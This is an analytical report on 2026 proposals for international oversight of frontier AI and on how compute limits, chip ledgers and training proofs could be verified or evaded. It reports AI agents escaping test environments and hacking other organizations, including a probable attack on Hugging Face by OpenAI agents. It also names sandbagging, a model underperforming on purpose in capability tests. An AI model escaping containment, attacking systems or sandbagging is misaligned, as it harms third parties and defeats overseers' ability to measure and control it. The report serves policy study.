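The closest existing counterpart to the FSB is a network of these government institutes. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded by Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its work more accurately.

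The members run tests together. They have compared how models behave in different languages, and in 2025 they tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. Much of what they learned was about testing itself, such as how a change in settings can alter a model's score. This work could help regulators, since a lack of detailed test requirements helped delay ICAO's distress-tracking rule for years. If the institutes can agree on how to measure a model's ability to break into a bank's computer systems, regulators could write that measure into a rule.

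But the institutes are not regulators, and they depend on others for access to the models. In 2026 the United States blocked Britain's institute from getting early access to new models, and it reportedly lifted the block in October. The Bank of England does not need the US government's permission to examine an American bank's subsidiary in London, because the subsidiary operates under British law. Parliament could similarly require developers to submit a model for testing before they sell it in Britain. But a developer could then launch elsewhere first, and the institute would lose the early warning that made access valuable.

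A stability board might help its members gain powers they lack, which is the best argument for setting up an AI board early. The FSB's Key Attributes did this for bank resolution by giving members a model for new laws. However, the FSB's members already supervised their banks and had just spent public money to rescue them, so they had the staff and the motive to legislate.

Most of the leading developers are American, and the United States has so far chosen voluntary commitments. The accord six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). An American delegate to an AI stability board could promise to encourage developers to follow the board's standards, but no federal law would yet require them to.

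## The 2026 proposals for an international AI institution, and what it could verify

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked other organizations. That autumn, governments, scientists and company leaders asked for more international cooperation. Most wanted common standards or shared information about incidents, and few wanted to ban anything. Several asked for verification without specifying what anyone would check.

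### The Finnish and Norwegian call

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is the most prominent appeal, launched on 21 September by President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway. They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

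Twenty-two leaders signed the call at its launch, on behalf of 20 countries and the European Commission. (InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) counts 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed.) The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. The call remains open to new signatories.

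Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding, names no thresholds and does not set up an agency. According to InfoCom, Stubb would personally like a UN body similar to the IAEA, but he left the form open to avoid alienating governments that distrust the UN. Støre also made the comparison to the IAEA, according to Anews. The organizers also chose not to ask for a pause in AI development. These choices made the call easier to sign and postponed questions on which the signatories might disagree.

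The IAEA offered countries access to nuclear technology in return for inspections. The call's closest equivalent is a promise that countries in every region will have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. That might attract Kenya or Moldova, but the United States and China already have plenty of both.

### The Paris declaration

France hosted a follow-up meeting on 9 November. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, governments and companies commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of non-sensitive test results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", including during training, which excludes copies that other people have already downloaded.

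Accounts differ on who signed. The Dutch government lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch list matches the countries whose leaders attended, including the host, according to *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (ABC Color, 2026), so it may include some governments that took part without signing. In both accounts, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

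The participants gave more detail than the September signatories about what companies should do, but were more cautious about institutions. They agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" rather than call for a body that sets standards and enables verification. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

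Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he will put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, sets out the two countries' plans to share testing practice and make international AI governance more "interoperable", but it creates no legal obligations.

### The scientists' letter and the company leaders

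On 13 October, 463 AI experts from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a narrower and more demanding proposal. They want developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks off the internet by default, a practice called air gapping. An international body would write standards for connecting such models safely. Developers would have to report every containment failure to this body, which would eventually publish the reports, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*.

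The air-gapping proposal comes closer to a prohibition than any of the governments' proposals, and it clearly identifies what to check. An inspector can determine whether a test network has an outside connection much more easily than whether a developer has been careful. But air gapping restricts testing more than commercial use, since a company has to connect an online service to outside networks to sell it.

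Not everyone sees a need for a new body. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has blamed the incidents mainly on poor engineering. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said a few days before the letter that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report, although Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call three weeks earlier.

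The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that several company leaders had already called for slower development. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments, so neither company gave up much by endorsing them.

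In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international bans, or "red lines", to be in force by the end of 2026. They did not say what the red lines should be, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, although many of them had signed an earlier statement against autonomous cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

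| Proposal | Standards | Coordination | Prohibition | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian call | Common standards, perhaps from a new institution | Incident reports; meetings when models cross capability thresholds | None | A task for the institution, with no method given |
| Paris declaration | Common framework for evaluation | Incident reports and early warnings | None | Outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
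| Scientists' letter | Containment standards from an international body | Registry of containment failures | No internet access by default for cyber-capable models | Independent oversight |
| Amodei's essay | None specified | Companies coordinate their pace; governments cooperate | None | Outside evaluators inside companies |
| "Red lines" appeal (2025) | None | An international agreement | Yes, but of unspecified uses or behaviour | "Clear and verifiable" limits, with no method given |

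### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

The Trump administration objects to global institutions more than to cooperation. According to Transformer, its AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported work among "likeminded nations" but criticized many existing efforts for promoting burdensome regulation or reflecting Chinese companies' influence. That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump had offered a day earlier to build an AI verification system for the biological weapons treaty, so the administration evidently thought it could support such a system without accepting global governance of AI.

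China's official position is more favorable to a UN institution. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 supports discussions within the UN on creating an international body to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. But China did not sign the September call, and the 2023 document also opposes using technological monopolies to disrupt AI supply chains. That objection would apply to a verification system that relied on American control over chips.

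The United States and China have preferred to deal with each other directly. Senior officials met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. After Trump met Xi Jinping that week, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next exchange was due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it simply an AI dialogue. Such a channel could help in an emergency, when one government needs to know whether the other ordered an attack or a company lost control of its agents, but it does not limit what either country builds.

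The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence but do not prescribe policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all member states, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

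Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the panel's first thematic brief in September and invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. The panel needs their help because it cannot order companies to hand over information, and neither UN body has the power to inspect.

### What an agreement could forbid

An AI agreement could ban purposes, as the BWC does, and governments could probably agree not to build AI for biological attacks. But such a ban would be as hard to verify as the BWC's. A trained model is a file of numbers, and nothing in the file records what its owner wants to use it for. The instructions people give the model would reveal more, but companies and armies would be very reluctant to show them to foreign inspectors.

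Limits on capabilities address the danger more directly. An agreement might, for example, forbid the release of any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help, and an inspector could test the model on that task in a laboratory. Success would be strong evidence that the model has the capability, but failure would be weaker evidence that it lacks it. The model might have succeeded with better tools or more computing time, or it might have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

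A developer usually learns what a model can do only after training it. A capability limit therefore works better as a condition for release than as a ban on training. It could also trigger a meeting, as Stubb and Støre propose. A false alarm would then mean a few days of unnecessary meetings in Geneva, whereas a false accusation under a ban could lead to sanctions.

People outside a company can detect some of the harmful behaviour of its AI systems. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. A duty to report such incidents is easier to police than a ban based on purpose, because the victim may report first. It does not help with failures that stay inside a company.

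Limits on compute are the least direct of the three, since a huge training run can produce a harmless model. But computing at this scale requires chips, which inspectors can count. Chips do not reproduce as bacteria do, so inspectors could keep a ledger of them, much as chemical inspectors do for listed chemicals.

### The traces of a large training run

The number of calculations in a training run is:

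operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). Each chip is capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the run achieves 40% of that theoretical speed, a share known as utilization. The run takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in less than three days. It would take about seven hours to pass the threshold of 10²⁴ that Trager and colleagues suggested for licences.

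A chip of that speed is roughly equivalent to an Nvidia H100, a 2022 model. If each costs $25,000, the developer spends $2.5 billion on chips. Each might draw 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so the site would need 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes use on average. The whole run would use 300 gigawatt-hours. The developer must order the chips from one of very few manufacturers, get a grid connection or build a power station, and put up buildings with cooling equipment that is visible from above. Hiding all of this from a foreign intelligence service would be far harder than hiding a fermenter.

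These traces show that a site could carry out the run, but not that it did. The same chips could spend those 90 days answering customers' questions, and a satellite photograph would look much the same. To tell the difference, inspectors would need evidence from inside the building, such as records of how the chips communicated or what software they ran.

Inspectors would also need to know which chips the site has. If newer chips are five times faster, 20,000 of them can do the work of 100,000 older ones, in a smaller building and probably with less power. A complete ledger of chips would require access to chip factories in China as well as in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

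### Ways around a compute limit

A developer could divide the run among ten sites of 14 megawatts each, none of which would stand out among ordinary data centres. Training normally requires the chips to exchange data constantly, which favours putting them in one place, but researchers have been reducing that need. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, with no loss of performance.

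The next year the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (fragments of text), using computers spread across three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this run took about 6 × 10²² operations, one five-thousandth as many as the example above. The run showed that the method works at that scale, but not that anyone could secretly coordinate 100,000 chips this way.

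Better algorithms are a bigger problem for a fixed limit. If the tenfold fall every two years in the estimates that Ho and colleagues cited continued, and chips got no faster, the model in the example would become steadily easier to reproduce:

| Years after the original run | Operations needed | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
| 2 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 |
| 4 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
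| 6 | 3 × 10²³ | 100 |

A limit of 10²⁶ operations would stop covering a model of this quality after about one year. Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but within six years they would be trying to monitor every owner of 100 chips, including many universities and hospitals. A compute limit can therefore only delay the spread of a dangerous capability and give governments time to prepare.

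Copying a finished model avoids the limit. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief or a legitimate customer who obtains the file does not need the chips, power or buildings used to train it. The file is like a frozen vial from which a laboratory can regrow its whole stock.

Finally, the chips remain useful when training ends. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If the new model uses 100 billion of its parameters at a time and the 100,000 chips run it at 10% utilization, they can produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies working at 50 tokens a second each. An agreement that counted only training would not cover what those copies did.

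### Methods that work and methods that do not exist yet

Satellite imagery is the most mature verification method. Epoch AI, a research group, combines it with building permits to estimate the power capacity of the largest AI data centres. Governments could make better estimates with their own satellites, without anyone's consent.

Checking a chip's location is also within reach. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which cannot travel faster than light:

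maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would help catch smuggled chips, as long as nobody has removed the secret key that identifies the chip. The reply time does not show what the chip is calculating.

Some chips can already sign a report on the software they are running, and companies sell this feature to customers who worry about privacy. However, in October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the Intel and AMD processors that such systems depend on, and carried it out with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine. A cloud company can guard against that with locks and cameras, but under an arms agreement the government being checked would own the building and control access to the machines.

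Researchers have also shown that a developer can prove how it trained a model, at least a small one. In the method that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), the developer gives a checker its training data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. The checker repeats parts of the training and tests whether the saved copies fit the data. In experiments on small language models, the method caught the known ways of faking such a record. It can only confirm training runs that the developer declares, so it cannot find hidden ones.

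Methods for detecting hidden training runs exist only as proposals. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit suggested that chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training, which chips on the market do not do. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to match every fingerprint to a declared run. If 1% of a country's million chips had taken part in a secret run and still held its fingerprint, a sample of only 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. This calculation assumes that inspectors know about all million chips and that nobody can erase the fingerprints.

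*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. One layer relies on security features built into chips, two on monitoring devices attached to chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI in this way, but much of the equipment still needs research and development.

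The verification layers that rely on people have the better record. The defector Pasechnik revealed the scale of the Soviet biological programme when satellites and diplomats had not. In Paris, governments committed to offer whistleblowers secure channels and protection from retaliation. But these channels connect whistleblowers to policymakers. An engineer on a secret government project would need to reach someone outside that government, and few countries will promise to protect an employee who does that.

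### Access and secrecy

The access inspectors need to detect a violation is usually also enough to let them steal confidential information. Training records reveal a developer's data and methods, and the logs of a running model reveal its customers. The proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001 partly over this conflict between verification and confidentiality, after its drafters let the host decide how much visitors would see. The Paris declaration gives developers similar discretion, asking them to support outside evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate" and consistent with their existing arrangements.

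Theft is a greater danger for AI than it was for most vaccine plants, because the whole product can be copied over a network. At one gigabit a second, copying the two-terabyte model would take about four and a half hours. One possible solution is a monitoring device inside the data centre that could examine everything but send out only a short message, such as whether the chips had stayed within their declared use. If it could transmit only 100 bits a day, it could not leak a useful part of the model in a human lifetime.

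The two governments would then have to trust the device. The United States would suspect that a Chinese-built monitor contained a hidden transmitter, and China would suspect that an American operator had fed the monitor false data. They could build the device together, or each could take apart randomly chosen devices. Negotiators have discussed similar arrangements for checking nuclear warheads for decades, but none is in regular use, which suggests that a quick agreement on AI would be difficult.

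Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed are easier to introduce because a company can admit them without a treaty. They might learn a great deal, but the company can limit their work or ask them to leave, and the Chinese government has no reason to accept their word about an American model. Other governments would have more reason to trust their findings if a government guaranteed their access by law and some of them reported to a body with foreign members.

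### Whether a crisis has to come first

Many people who study international institutions expect governments to act only after a disaster. Finance and aviation provide a good deal of support for this view. The G20 created the FSB after the 2008 crash, and governments wrote the aircraft tracking rules after MH370 disappeared. BWC members took a new interest in verification after the Gulf War exposed the threat from Iraq. If AI follows the same pattern, a call from 20 countries will lead to little until a failure does much more damage than the attack on Hugging Face.

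Yet a crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for international controls. The Biological Weapons Convention did not follow a biological attack, and the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk did not lead to inspections. The Bush administration rejected the convention's draft verification protocol in 2001 and did not reconsider after letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States that autumn, a few months later.

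A disaster seems to produce an institution when the main powers all see themselves as victims and already have something to build on. In 2009 the G20 governments had all suffered losses from the same crash, and they could expand the existing Financial Stability Forum. An AI disaster might not unite them. If AI agents running in one country shut down hospitals in another, the government of the country that was hit would first ask whether the other government had ordered it. Without a trusted way to examine the logs, it might well respond with sanctions or an attack.

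The summer's incidents were a mild test, and within four months they had helped produce the Finnish and Norwegian call, the scientists' letter and the Paris declaration, but no new institution. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks a world agreement is the wrong priority. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiations would take years while companies carried on, whereas under European law and existing laws against hacking, executives could already face prison and their companies fines in the billions. Enforcing these laws would be quicker, but it depends on the governments where the companies operate, and it would not reassure China and the United States about each other's developers.

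Waiting is also riskier for AI than it was for aviation. The tracking standard became applicable four years and eight months after the loss of MH370, and aircraft changed little in that time. If algorithms kept improving at the estimated rate, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall more than two-hundredfold over the same period. Negotiators who began after a disaster might finish a limit on 100,000-chip data centres when fewer than 500 chips were enough to produce such a model.
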